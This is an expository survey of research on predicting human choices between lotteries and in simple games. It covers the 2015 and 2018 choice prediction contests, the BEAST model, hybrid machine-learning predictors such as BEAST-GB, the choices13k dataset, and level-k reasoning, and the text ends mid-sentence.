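Another contest that year used market entry games, in which players repeatedly decide whether to enter a market that pays less as more of them enter. The winning model assumed that people respond strongly to average payoffs, start with some biases, and rely on small samples of their past experience.

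*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes two 2011 contests that used simple extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence. Player 1 chooses "in" or "out". Choosing "out" fixes both players' payoffs, while choosing "in" lets Player 2 determine them by choosing left or right. Entrants had data on 120 games and had to predict choices in 120 others. There was one contest for each player's choices, with 14 entries in each.

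The organisers' own published model treated people as a mixture of types who follow different rules, such as maximizing their worst payoff, maximizing the two players' total payoff, or making the payoffs as equal as possible. It ranked eighth at predicting Player 1's choices, with a mean squared error of 0.00853 against the winner's 0.00735, and eleventh at predicting Player 2's choices, with 0.00415 against 0.00346.

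### Fourteen anomalies in one experiment

Erev, Ert and Ori Plonsky organised the 2015 contest to try to answer Roth's complaint with a single model for many situations. They first defined a space of choice problems with 11 dimensions. The dimensions cover the payoffs and probabilities of two options, the number and spread of the possible outcomes, whether the options' payoffs move together, whether one option's probabilities are hidden, and whether people get feedback.

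They then picked 30 problems from this space to reproduce 14 known anomalies. They gave the problems to 125 students at two Israeli universities. Each student faced each problem 25 times. For the first five choices they saw only the description, and after each later choice they also saw what both options had paid. At the end, the students received real money for one randomly chosen trial. The table gives the results in shekels. The first ten rows show choices without feedback, and the last four are averages over the trials with feedback.

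| Anomaly | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 58% took a sure 3 over an 80% chance of 4, but only 39% took a 25% chance of 3 over a 20% chance of 4 |
| Reflection effect | 35% took an even chance of 2 over a sure 1, but 58% took an even chance of losing 2 over a sure loss of 1 |
| Overweighting of rare events | 55% took a 1% chance of 101 (otherwise 1) over a sure 2 |
| Loss aversion | 34% accepted an even chance of winning or losing 50 |
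| Low stakes remove loss aversion | 49% accepted an even chance of winning or losing 1 |
| St. Petersburg paradox | 38% took a gamble with a small chance of a very large prize over its expected value of 9 |
| Ellsberg paradox | 37% took an unknown chance of 10 over a known 50% chance |
| Break-even effect | 58% took a risk that could wipe out a loss, 48% a similar risk that could not |
| Get-something effect | 35% gambled when only the safe option guaranteed a gain, 41% when both did |
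| Splitting effect | 49.9% took a gamble with a top prize of 50, and 50.4% took it after part of that prize became 44 or 48 |
| Underweighting of rare events | 33% took a 5% chance of 20 over a sure 1 |
| Reversed reflection | 60% took an 80% chance of 4 over a sure 3, but 40% took an 80% chance of losing 4 over a sure loss of 3 |
| Payoff variability effect | 99% took a sure 3 over a sure 2, but 85% took the better of two gambles that paid off in opposite events |
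| Correlation effect | 97% took the better gamble when both paid off in the same event |

All 14 effects went in the expected direction, some only barely, and most were smaller than in the original studies. In the first problem, for example, 58% preferred the sure amount, compared with 80% in Kahneman and Tversky's study.

Because researchers had selected these problems for their anomalies, the organisers also drew 60 problems at random from the same space and gave them to 161 students. In the 46 problems with known probabilities and unequal expected values, the students chose the option with the higher expected value 64% of the time before feedback and 67% after it. Before feedback, they chose it significantly less than half the time in only two of these problems. A model that described only the anomalies would therefore miss people's general tendency to choose the option with the higher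 expected value.

Feedback pushed people toward whichever option paid more on most trials, even if its average was lower. One problem offered a sure 29 or a gamble that paid between 31 and 35 on 80% of trials and 6 on the rest, for an average of 27.6. People chose the gamble half the time before feedback and 68% of the time after it.

### How BEAST works

The organisers published a model called BEAST, for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, as the one to beat. It treats the population as a collection of simulated agents, each of whom chooses option A over option B when

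(EV_A − EV_B) + (S_A − S_B) + e > 0.

EV is an option's expected value, which the agent calculates correctly when the probabilities are known. S is the average of one to three imagined outcomes for that option. The error term e is a random number from a normal distribution centred on zero, except when one option is clearly better in every respect, in which case e is zero.

The agent imagines each outcome with one of four sampling tools:

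- Unbiased: the agent draws an outcome according to the true probabilities. It uses the same "luck level", a random number between 0 and 1, for both options, so a lucky draw for one is a lucky draw for the other.
- Uniform: the agent draws in the same way but treats every possible outcome as equally likely. This gives rare prizes too much weight.
- Sign: the agent makes an unbiased draw, then replaces every gain with the same large gain and every loss with the same large loss, equal to the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the problem. Only winning, losing or getting nothing then matters.
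- Contingent pessimism: the agent imagines the worst outcome of each option. It does this only if the problem offers some gain and the two worst outcomes are sufficiently different. Otherwise it uses the uniform tool.

The pessimistic tool resembles the first step of the priority heuristic. But BEAST averages the tool's output with other draws and adds the result to the expected values, so these can outweigh it. Erev and colleagues chose this design because people responded to how much a mistake would cost. In two of the problems, a gamble paid more than a sure amount most of the time but less on average. In the last five trials, after feedback, 50% took the gamble when it cost them 1 shekel on average and 21% when it cost them 3. A rule based only on which option usually pays more would predict the same choice in both problems.

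The model has six parameters, each of which sets the upper end of a range from which the agents' own values are drawn at random. The best fit to the 90 problems was:

| Parameter | Value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 7 | the standard deviation of the error, in shekels |
| κ | 3 | the number of imagined outcomes |
| β | 2.6 | the initial tendency to use the three biased tools |
| γ | 0.5 | how similar the worst outcomes can be before pessimism switches off |
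| φ | 0.07 | the aversion to unknown probabilities |
| θ | 1 | the sensitivity to feedback |

Only the first four affect choices between fully described lotteries without feedback.

### A worked example

In the high-odds problem, scaled down to a sure 3 against an 80% chance of 4, the expected values are 3 and 3.2. The first term is therefore −0.2, a slight advantage for the gamble. The tools produce these draws:

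| Tool | Sure 3 | Gamble | Average advantage of the sure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3 | 4 (80%) or 0 (20%) | −0.2 |
| Uniform | 3 | 4 (50%) or 0 (50%) | +1.0 |
| Sign | 4 | 4 (80%) or 0 (20%) | +0.8 |
| Contingent pessimism | 3 | 0 | +3.0 |

Suppose an agent makes two draws. The first is unbiased and gives 3 for the sure option and 4 for the gamble. The second is pessimistic and gives 3 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble. The averages are 3 and 2, so the sampling term is +1 and the total before noise is +0.8. If the agent's error has a standard deviation of 3.5, it chooses the sure 3 with probability 0.59. If both draws had been unbiased and had given 4 for the gamble, the total would have been −1.2 and the probability would have been 0.37.

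Averaging over all possible draws and agents gives a predicted choice rate of about 55% for the sure 3, close to the observed 58%. In the low-odds problem (a 25% chance of 3 against a 20% chance of 4), both options can pay nothing, so their worst outcomes are identical and the pessimism tool is not used. The uniform tool replaces it and treats the two prizes as equally likely, which favours the larger one. The model predicts that about 55% will choose the chance of 4, against an observed 61%. It reproduces this reversal, which expected utility theory cannot, and does so without a curved value function or probability weights.

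The size of the stakes matters because the error is measured in shekels. With the original payoffs of 3,000 and 4,000, the error would be negligible, and the same parameters would predict that about 59% choose the sure amount. Kahneman and Tversky found 80%, although their participants were choosing between hypothetical payoffs.

### Feedback and unknown probabilities

After *t* trials with feedback, the probability that an agent uses one of the biased tools for a given draw is

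β_i / (β_i + 1 + t^θ_i),

where β_i and θ_i are the agent's own values. For an agent in the middle of both ranges (1.3 and 0.5), this falls from 57% before feedback to 39% after one trial and 20% after 19. The unbiased tool takes over, and it now draws from the payoffs that the agent has actually seen.

This explains how the same people can overweight rare events at first and underweight them later. If an agent recalls three past trials, there is an 86% chance that none of them includes an event that happens 5% of the time. In the high-odds problem, the gamble beats the sure 3 on 80% of trials, so it did better in most recalled trials. People's choices also shifted towards the gamble, from 42% before feedback to 65% in the last five trials.

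When the probabilities of option B are hidden, the agent first estimates B's value. It averages the expected value B would have if all its outcomes were equally likely with the expected value of option A, then moves the result toward B's worst outcome. Suppose A is a 10% chance of 10 and B is an unknown chance of 10. The two values are 5 and 1, which average 3, and putting 5% of the weight on the worst outcome of 0 lowers the estimate to 2.85. This is well above A's value of 1, and 82% of people chose B at first. Each observed payoff then moves the agent's estimate a twentieth of the way toward that payoff. B's true chance was also 10%, and the share of choices for B fell to 66% by the last five trials.

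BEAST describes individuals less well. People repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before feedback and 83% after it, while the model's agents did so less than 65% of the time. Erev and colleagues also conceded that the model is inelegant and that they had added some of its details to capture results they had already seen. It might have overfitted the 90 problems, so they opened the contest to others.

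### The results of the 2015 contest

The organisers announced the contest in January 2015 and ran the test experiment in April, with 60 new random problems and 160 students. They withheld the results until entries closed in May. Every entry had to reproduce the 14 anomalies and include a description clear enough for another modeller to rebuild the model. The prize was co-authorship of the paper.

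Of the 53 teams that registered, 25 submitted a model. Fourteen were variants of BEAST, three were versions of prospect theory whose parameters changed with the situation, seven used statistics or machine learning, and one relied on memories of past instances. Variants of BEAST took the first 12 places. The original BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0098 on the new problems, compared with 0.0073 on the problems used to fit it, so it had overfitted only a little. Its equivalent number of observations (ENO) was 12.07, meaning that it predicted the next person's choices about as well as the average of 12 other people's choices did. The winning model, by Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen, added a correction for options with many outcomes or unknown probabilities and had an error of 0.0089 and an ENO of 13.51.

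An expected utility model with noise, which the organisers tested for comparison, had an error of 0.0183. The contest did not identify a single best model, because resampling the test problems showed that 12 other entries were statistically indistinguishable from the winner. They shared sensitivity to expected value, a preference for the option that pays more most of the time, and some further biases. The contest drew many BEAST variants, partly because the rules gave entrants the organisers' code and only four months to improve on it.

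Machine learning did poorly, and four of the seven statistical entries came last. Erev and colleagues later trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the 90 published problems. It would have finished last in the contest when given only the numbers that define each problem. Ho and Griffiths attribute such results to the trade-off between bias and variance, since 90 problems are very few for learning a function of 11 variables from scratch.

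When Erev and colleagues gave the forest 13 inputs based on the ideas in BEAST, its error fell to 0.0098, the same as BEAST's. These inputs included the difference in expected value and the difference between each option's chances of paying more. The researchers then removed groups of inputs to see which mattered:

| Inputs removed | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0098 |
| Expected values | 0.0168 |
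| Which option usually pays more | 0.0156 |
| Any one of the three biased tools | 0.0104–0.0109 |
| All three biased tools | 0.0162 |

The biased tools can largely stand in for one another, so these results don't show that people use those particular three.

### The first hybrids

Noti, Levi and colleagues had already entered a model of this kind in the contest, described in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016). They used support vector machines, a standard method for learning a curve from examples, and trained a separate one for each block of five trials. The inputs were the numbers defining the problem, 16 behavioural features mostly derived from BEAST, and the model's predictions for earlier blocks. They also shrank very small probabilities as feedback accumulated, so a 1% chance counted as 0.5% in the second block and 0.2% in the fifth.

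Behavioural features taken from BEAST made their machine learning model competitive. It had the best score of any entry that was not a variant of BEAST, but its error of 0.0124 was still higher than BEAST's.

Plonsky, Erev and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Forest*, also combined a random forest with psychological features, and reported significantly better predictions than the best existing methods from a choice prediction contest. Their model's inputs included both BEAST's prediction and the ideas it is calculated from. The next contest tested whether including the prediction helped on new data.

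### The 2018 contest

In 2018 the organisers extended the space of problems so that both options could have up to ten outcomes. Entrants could train on 210 problems, including the 150 from 2015, and had to predict choice rates on 60 new ones. Of the 46 teams that registered, 20 submitted models in time. Plonsky and colleagues report these results, along with those of two models that the organisers had published as baselines:

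| Model | Method | ENO |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Machine learning with BEAST's prediction and ideas as inputs | 23.7 |
| Second place | Modified BEAST, no machine learning | 22.7 |
| Psychological Forest (baseline) | Machine learning with BEAST's prediction and ideas as inputs | 19.8 |
| BEAST.sd (baseline) | Modified BEAST, no machine learning | 18.5 |
| 16th place | Machine learning with no behavioural theory | 15.2 |

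The winning team used the same inputs as Psychological Forest but replaced the random forest with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the machine learning mostly made small corrections to an existing theory.

Ho and Griffiths cite this contest as evidence that relatively generic machine learning can outperform psychological theories when trained on 210 problems, but the results support a weaker conclusion. The winner depended on BEAST, and its lead over the best purely behavioural model was well within the margin of error. The only entry without any behavioural theory was significantly worse than the winner, although it reached an ENO of 15.2 from a small training set.

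A separate track asked entrants to predict how each of 30 people would choose in five problems, using data on the same people's choices in 25 others. Each person had made 25 choices per problem. None of the 12 entries beat a naive forecast that each person would do what the average person did in that problem. The naive forecast had a mean squared error of 0.0940, and the winning entry had 0.0941. The data on each person's earlier choices gave the entrants no usable advantage, although a better method might have found one.

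### Comparing the theories on prospect theory's ground

Unlike prospect theory and the priority heuristic, BEAST was designed to predict the effects of feedback, so Plonsky and colleagues compared the models only on choices with known probabilities and no feedback. They fitted the adjustable models to 182 problems and tested all the models on 48 others. They also used each model's prediction as an input to a random forest, together with the numbers defining the problem.

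| Model | MSE on its own | ENO on its own | ENO as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.57 | 3.72 |

(In decision by sampling, people make a series of simple comparisons between payoffs or probabilities, drawing some of the comparison values from memory.)

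The priority heuristic's ENO of 0.57 means that observing one person's choice would have given a better forecast. The researchers tried to be fair to the heuristic by applying it only where the expected values were within a factor of two of each other. Elsewhere, they predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value. Much of the heuristic's error comes from its all-or-nothing predictions. Such predictions also account for most of the difference in accuracy between the two versions of prospect theory, which use the same equations except that only one converts its values into choice probabilities.

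BEAST and the better version of prospect theory both include noise, so noise does not explain why BEAST predicted choices better. BEAST did have some advantages, because its parameters were fitted to more data, including choices with feedback, and its developers had looked at some of the training problems while building it. But the 48 test problems were new to every model. When prospect theory was fitted to the training problems, its loss aversion factor was only 1.14, compared with 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, and its value function was closer to a straight line. On randomly drawn problems with small real stakes, the best version of prospect theory was much closer to plain expected value than the original was.

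### Why a theory's prediction and its parts both help

Plonsky and colleagues call the individual ideas in a theory "insights" and its numerical predictions "foresights". There was reason to doubt that foresights would be useful, because experts may know which factors matter without knowing how to combine them. In a 1972 study, pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated features they thought important, and predicted how long each patient would live. A statistical formula that combined their ratings predicted survival far better than the pathologists did, and adding their overall predictions to the formula didn't always improve it.

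In the 2018 data, however, both Psychological Forest and the winning model did worse when the researchers removed either kind of input. The researchers repeated the test on the extensive-form games from 2011, using the organisers' original model and the rules it was made of:

| Inputs besides the payoffs | Error for Player 1 | Error for Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the model's prediction | 0.00693 | 0.00400 |
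| The rules only | 0.00768 | 0.00462 |
| The model's prediction only | 0.00985 | 0.00735 |

With both kinds of input, the forest beat the winner of the original contest for Player 1, though not for Player 2.

The two kinds of input probably make up for different weaknesses. BEAST's prediction already reflects how expected values, biases and noise combine, which is hard to learn from 210 problems. But the prediction is a single number, which doesn't show how BEAST arrived at it. Two problems might both get a prediction of 60%, one because the expected values differ slightly and the other because a strong bias outweighs a large difference in expected value. If BEAST overstates that bias, the algorithm needs the components to correct the second prediction without changing the first.

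The algorithm can also use a badly calibrated prediction, as long as the prediction separates problems in which people behave differently. For example, a decision tree can learn that people choose an option 65% of the time when a theory predicts 100%. This is why the all-or-nothing models improved so much when their predictions were used as inputs to a random forest.

### Valuation without planning

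Choosing between two described lotteries requires valuing them but not planning, which is the main limit on what these contests show. Even an ideal chooser would have no later moves to work out, so it is unsurprising that a predictor can succeed without search.

Participants made each choice 25 times, but the task did not require planning. Their choices did not affect later payoffs, and they saw what the rejected option would have paid, so they had no reason to try an inferior option to learn about it.

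The successful predictors used some optimization. BEAST calculates both expected values exactly, and removing this information from the random forest raised its error by more than 70%. Predicting people's choices in these problems required knowing which option was better and by how much, even though people often chose the worse one.

The extensive-form games came closer to testing planning, because a rational Player 1 has to work out how Player 2 would respond to "in". This search is only one move deep, with two possible replies, and the organisers' model included it as one rule among several. Neither those games nor the lotteries can show how well a predictor without search would do when a good choice depends on a long sequence of moves.

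### Steering choices instead of predicting them

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) later invited teams to compete at influencing people's choices instead of predicting them. Teams could use either quantitative models or qualitative psychological principles. Participants chose between two options 100 times, trying to collect as many rewards as possible. Each team's method determined when the rewards would appear, to make people choose one target option as often as possible. The method had to assign 25 rewards to each option, so it couldn't give the target more rewards.

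*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one of the entries. It rewarded people in a regular sequence for choosing the target option, with gradually longer gaps between rewards. If they chose the other option, they at first got nothing and the pattern was suspended. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports the results. According to Loewenstein's summary in *Towards Choice Engineering*, the most effective method was to design the rewards with a quantitative model.

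Designing a reward schedule to influence choices is a harder test of a model than forecasting choices on randomly drawn problems. There are about 10^46 ways to place 25 rewards for each option in 100 trials, and a designer who uses a model to find the most effective schedule will tend to select ones whose influence the model overestimates. An error that rarely matters on random problems can therefore make the chosen schedule fail. The designer may also have to search through many schedules, even if the model of the participant never looks ahead.

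## Large datasets of lotteries and matrix games, 2019 to 2026

The prediction contests of 2015 and 2018 gave entrants between 90 and 210 problems to learn from, and machine learning without theory did poorly on so little data. Researchers have since tried to fix this by generating artificial training data from a theory or by collecting many more choices from people.

### Training a network on a theory first

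A theory such as BEAST gives a predicted choice rate for any lottery problem, including problems that no person has faced. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used this to train a neural network in three steps:

1. They generated about 100,000 new problems of the kind used in the 2015 contest, and another 85,000 of the 2018 kind, and calculated BEAST's prediction for each.
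2. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions from the numbers that define a problem.
3. They continued the training on people's real choices, adjusting the network in very small steps so that it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST.

After the second step, the network roughly copies BEAST. The third step corrects the network where people behave differently from BEAST. The finished network needs only the description of the problem, whereas the winner of the 2018 contest needed BEAST's prediction as an input every time.

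On the 2015 test problems, the pretrained network had an MSE of 0.0053, compared with about 0.009 for the contest's winner and 0.0739 for a network trained only on the contest's training problems. On the 2018 test problems, the pretrained network had an MSE of 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for the contest's winner.

Both test sets were already public, and Bourgin and colleagues had tried about 20,000 network settings, so their predictions were not blind. They warn that researchers can end up tuning their models to a published test set. The test sets were also small, and BEAST's error varied widely across 100 random samples of 210 problems that the team drew from a larger dataset.

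Their other contribution was that larger dataset, choices13k, which contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, nearly 50 times as many problems as the 2018 contest used. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each answered 20 problems, 16 with feedback and 4 without, and earned $0.75 plus a tenth of their winnings on one randomly selected problem. An average of 16 people answered each problem.

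The team used choices13k to measure how much pretraining on a theory, BEAST, helped at different amounts of data. They trained one network from scratch and another that had first learned to copy BEAST. With 1% of the training data, the errors were 0.039 from scratch and 0.016 with pretraining. With a quarter of the data, the pretrained network's advantage shrank to 0.0009, and with all of it the errors were 0.00947 and 0.00945. For this kind of network, pretraining on a theory mainly reduced the amount of data needed, and it also made training faster.

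*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) applies the same idea to lotteries described in words, pretraining models on 20,000 numerical problems labelled with BEAST's predictions.

### Copying an ideal learner, then tuning on people

BEAST is a theory of how people actually choose. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, started instead from a model of ideal reasoning and applied the method to learning concepts rather than choosing lotteries.

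One of their tasks was the number game, in which a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100 according to a rule. People see a few of these numbers and judge which others the program is likely to produce. A Bayesian model of the task starts with a list of 5,084 possible rules, such as "even numbers" or "numbers from 50 to 60", and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities using the examples.

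Suppose the examples are 66 and 78. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100, so a program that picks from them at random produces this pair with probability (1/16)², or 1 in 256. For a program that picks from the 50 even numbers, the probability is 1 in 2,500. The examples therefore favour "multiples of 6" over "even numbers" by about ten to one, before accounting for the priors. To predict whether the program will produce some other number, the model averages over all the rules, weighting each by its updated probability.

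Summing over 5,084 rules is feasible, but with richer sets of rules the sum is usually intractable. Lake and colleagues avoid it by training a network on generated exercises. For each exercise, they draw a rule at random from the prior and generate examples that follow it, which takes almost no calculation. The network learns to predict further answers from the examples alone. After 100,000 exercises, its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's, and each took a single pass through the network.

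The team then trained the network on people's judgments about 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 others. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of people who said yes, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on people's judgments. For the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigned a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6", a rule that people mostly missed or found unconvincing. Training on people's judgments made the network rely much more on simple rules, such as odd or even numbers and numbers with the same last digit.

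Most of this improvement came from fitting the model to people rather than from using a network. The number game is simple enough that Lake and colleagues could also tune the Bayesian model directly, with over 500,000 parameters. That gave a correlation of 0.78 and about four-fifths of the network's gain in log-likelihood, but most Bayesian models can't be tuned this way. The combined method also predicted people best in the team's three other tasks, which involved logical rules, simple categories and an invented language of instructions.

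### Loosening the theory step by step

A network that predicts well may reveal little about why people choose as they do. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tried to get explanations out of choices13k by training networks that had to obey a theory's basic assumptions but could learn everything else. They analysed 9,831 problems and relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

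- **Expected utility:** the network learns a utility function of any shape, but it has to multiply each utility by the stated probability and add the results.
- **Prospect theory:** the network also learns how much weight to give each probability.
- **Separate values:** the network can use any formula to value a gamble, but it has to value each gamble without looking at the other.
- **No restrictions:** the network sees both gambles together and returns a choice rate.

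If relaxing an assumption improves predictions on new problems, people's choices probably violate that assumption. The expected utility network predicted the majority choice in 81.4% of problems, the prospect theory network in 82.3%, and the unrestricted network in 84.8%. Error fell most at the last step, which allowed the value of one gamble to depend on the other.

The networks' learned curves closely resembled the ones theorists had designed by hand. Utility rose more slowly as payoffs grew, and gains and losses had different effects. The learned curves also gave extra weight to unlikely events, although much less than researchers usually find when they apply prospect theory. None of 21 other well-known theories predicted choices better than the learned version of prospect theory.

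The ranking of the models depended on the amount of data. With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, BEAST did best, and cumulative prospect theory beat original prospect theory, which is less restricted. With thousands of problems, the unrestricted network overtook BEAST, and original prospect theory overtook cumulative prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple.

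To find out which features of the other gamble mattered, they returned to the structure of prospect theory and let its curves vary with the problem. Letting the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only slightly, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a great deal. Adding the probabilities brought little further gain.

They then built a simpler model, the mixture of theories, with two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities. One utility function treats gains and losses alike, and the other is loss-averse. One weighting uses the stated probabilities, and the other exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how these are blended. For example, if a loss of 10 is worth −10 under the first utility function and −20 under the loss-averse one, and the network gives the loss-averse function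 a quarter of the weight, the loss counts as −12.5. The highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility function the model used.

This model predicted 84.2% of majority choices, nearly as many as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. It still does some optimization, because it scores both gambles and gives the higher-scoring one the higher probability. When one gamble is better in every respect, the model instead predicts a fixed choice rate learned from the data, without scoring the gambles.

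### What the networks learned about their participants

That fixed rate may reflect the participants more than human choice in general. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on either choices13k or data from the 2015 contest, whose participants were students in a laboratory, and tested each model on both datasets. If the networks trained on choices13k had learned how people in general choose between lotteries, they should also have predicted the students' choices well. The table gives the MSE on test problems.

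| Model | Tested on students | Tested on choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then trained on students | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then trained on choices13k | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |
| Same network trained on choices13k only | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |

Each network did well on the population it was trained on and badly on the other. The network trained on thousands of online problems predicted the students less accurately than BEAST did. The two groups had behaved differently, and overfitting in the usual sense can't explain the errors, because each network was accurate on new problems from its own dataset.

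The laboratory and online results differed most clearly in problems where one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level. In nearly all such problems, 84% to 100% of people in the laboratory chose the dominating gamble. Online, the share ranged from 62% to 97%. More generally, online choice rates were closer to 50% whenever one option was clearly better.

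Thomas and colleagues suspected that online participants were simply less careful. They took the network trained on students and added two assumptions, that some participants guess and that the rest choose less decisively than the students did. When they fitted these assumptions to the online data, the best estimate was that 27.6% of participants guess. For the others, the model multiplies the log-odds of each choice by 0.62. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing an option divided by the probability of not choosing it, so shrinking them moves a forecast towards 50%.)

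Suppose the original network predicts that 95% of students will take an option. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Multiplying by 0.62 gives about 1.84, or a probability of 86%. Including the 27.6% who guess lowers the forecast to 76%.

These two adjustments alone cut the network's error on the choices13k test problems from 0.0277 to 0.0153, closing more than half of the gap to networks trained on that dataset. They also raised its error on the students from 0.0053 to 0.0143. The improvement supports the carelessness explanation but doesn't prove it, since smaller stakes, for example, might also make people choose less consistently. Either way, a predictor trained on one population can need correcting before use on another.

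### Fifty-eight models and the one left out

In 2022, Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia compared 58 published models on more than 1,800 problems from 19 datasets. Each problem offered two gambles with at most two outcomes each, and participants got no feedback. The researchers fitted each model to each person separately, then used it to predict that person's choices in other problems. A version of cumulative prospect theory predicted best, both on problems with only gains and on problems that mixed gains and losses.

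They had excluded models that need simulation to make predictions, including BEAST, because such models are hard to fit. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST, which Ori Plonsky helped develop. They first dropped four datasets, three because the problem labels didn't match the recorded choices and one because many problems appeared twice, so the same problem could appear in both the training and test data. This left 1,565 problems in 15 datasets.

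They also tested AdaBEAST, a more flexible version that leaves out the expected values BEAST calculates and relies on imagined outcomes alone. It also lets each biased sampling tool have its own probability, and some of its agents imagine many outcomes. An agent who imagines many unbiased outcomes arrives at roughly the expected value without calculating it.

When the models predicted choices by people whose other choices were in the training data, BEAST did reasonably well on mixed problems and poorly on problems with only gains. AdaBEAST ranked fifth on mixed problems and tenth on gain-only problems. Prospect theory still ranked first, though its lead over AdaBEAST on gain-only problems was only marginally significant.

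BEAST did worst on problems designed to change people's choices by manipulating the context. AdaBEAST beat all 58 rivals on both datasets that consisted entirely of randomly drawn problems. One of these datasets came from experiments by BEAST's developers, which made it a favorable test for AdaBEAST.

The ranking changed again when the models were tested on new people. Each model's forecast for a new person was its average prediction for everyone else who had faced the same problem. On mixed problems, BEAST and AdaBEAST were both in the top three and did not differ significantly from prospect theory. On gains, a different theory ranked first, but AdaBEAST was not significantly worse.

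He and his colleagues had concluded that a good model needs curved value functions and weighted probabilities, because all their top models had both. AdaBEAST succeeds without either, so they can't be essential for predicting choices. But its success doesn't establish that people imagine outcomes the way it assumes, since very different mechanisms can give nearly the same choice rates.

### BEAST-GB

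The combination of BEAST and gradient boosting that won the 2018 contest is now called BEAST-GB. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that it predicts more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data.

On choices13k, it had an MSE of 0.00842 and captured 96.2% of the predictable variation in choice rates, as Plonsky and colleagues had found in an earlier version of the paper. With only 2% of the training data, it predicted choices better than Peterson and colleagues' unrestricted network did with all of it. BEAST alone, with its 2015 parameters, captured 65.8%. Refitted to choices13k, BEAST captured 88.3%, about the same as the unrestricted network.

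The researchers then removed the psychological inputs to see whether they still mattered with so much data. Without BEAST's prediction, the model did almost as well, so the algorithm could apparently learn how to combine the theory's ideas. Removing the ideas but keeping the prediction raised the error to 0.00877, and removing both raised it to 0.00915, about 9% above the full model's error. The theory was therefore still useful with thousands of problems, but most of the model's accuracy came from the data.

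BEAST is fairly accurate on choices13k even without retraining. The researchers also tested what a theory contributes when its own predictions are bad, using the 15 datasets from the many-model comparison and this time predicting the choice rates of new people. BEAST without retraining captured only 36% of the predictable variation, while the best version of prospect theory captured 93.8%. BEAST-GB captured 94.8%, a small but statistically significant lead, and BEAST's prediction was still the most important input to BEAST-GB.

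BEAST's predictions were poor forecasts but still useful inputs, like those of the all-or-nothing models in the 2018 data. They had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's choice rates, so they put the problems in roughly the right order. BEAST's main fault was overestimating people's sensitivity to expected value, which the learning algorithm could correct from the data.

The 15 datasets came from different laboratories and populations, so Plonsky and colleagues could also use them to test for the problem that Thomas and colleagues had found. They trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and predicted choices in the one left out, repeating this for each experiment. On average, the model captured 85.3% of the predictable variation. Most of what it had learned therefore applied to new experiments, though it did less well than when it had data from the same experiments, as one would expect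 if each experiment has its own peculiarities.

Some problems appeared in more than one experiment, so the models could be compared with a baseline that predicts the choice rate observed on the same problem in other experiments. BEAST-GB's error on these problems was 0.0123, 10% lower than the baseline's, and none of the older behavioural models beat the baseline. Observed rates contain sampling noise and effects specific to one experiment, and a model fitted to many problems can average some of this out.

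However, all 15 experiments used simple lotteries with described probabilities, so they test whether a model transfers to new people and laboratories, but not whether it transfers to other kinds of decisions.

### Equilibrium and levels of reasoning

In a game, a player's best choice depends on what someone else will do. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing only their own. Level-*k* models assume less. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

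In the following game, the row player chooses A or B and the column player chooses C or D at the same time. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40, 15 | 10, 25 |
| **B** | 20, 10 | 20, 20 |

A level-1 row player expects C and D to be equally likely. Choosing A then gives 25 on average and choosing B gives 20, so this player chooses A. A level-1 column player expects an average of 12.5 from C and 22.5 from D, and so chooses D. A level-2 row player expects the column player to choose D. Against D, A gives 10 and B gives 20, so the level-2 player chooses B.

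The pair B and D is also the only equilibrium. The row player does better with B against D, and the column player does better with D against B. The second level of reasoning is enough to reach the equilibrium choice here, although the player never checks whether the two strategies are best responses to each other.

People make mistakes, so modellers usually replace the best response with a noisy one, often using the same logistic curve as for lotteries:

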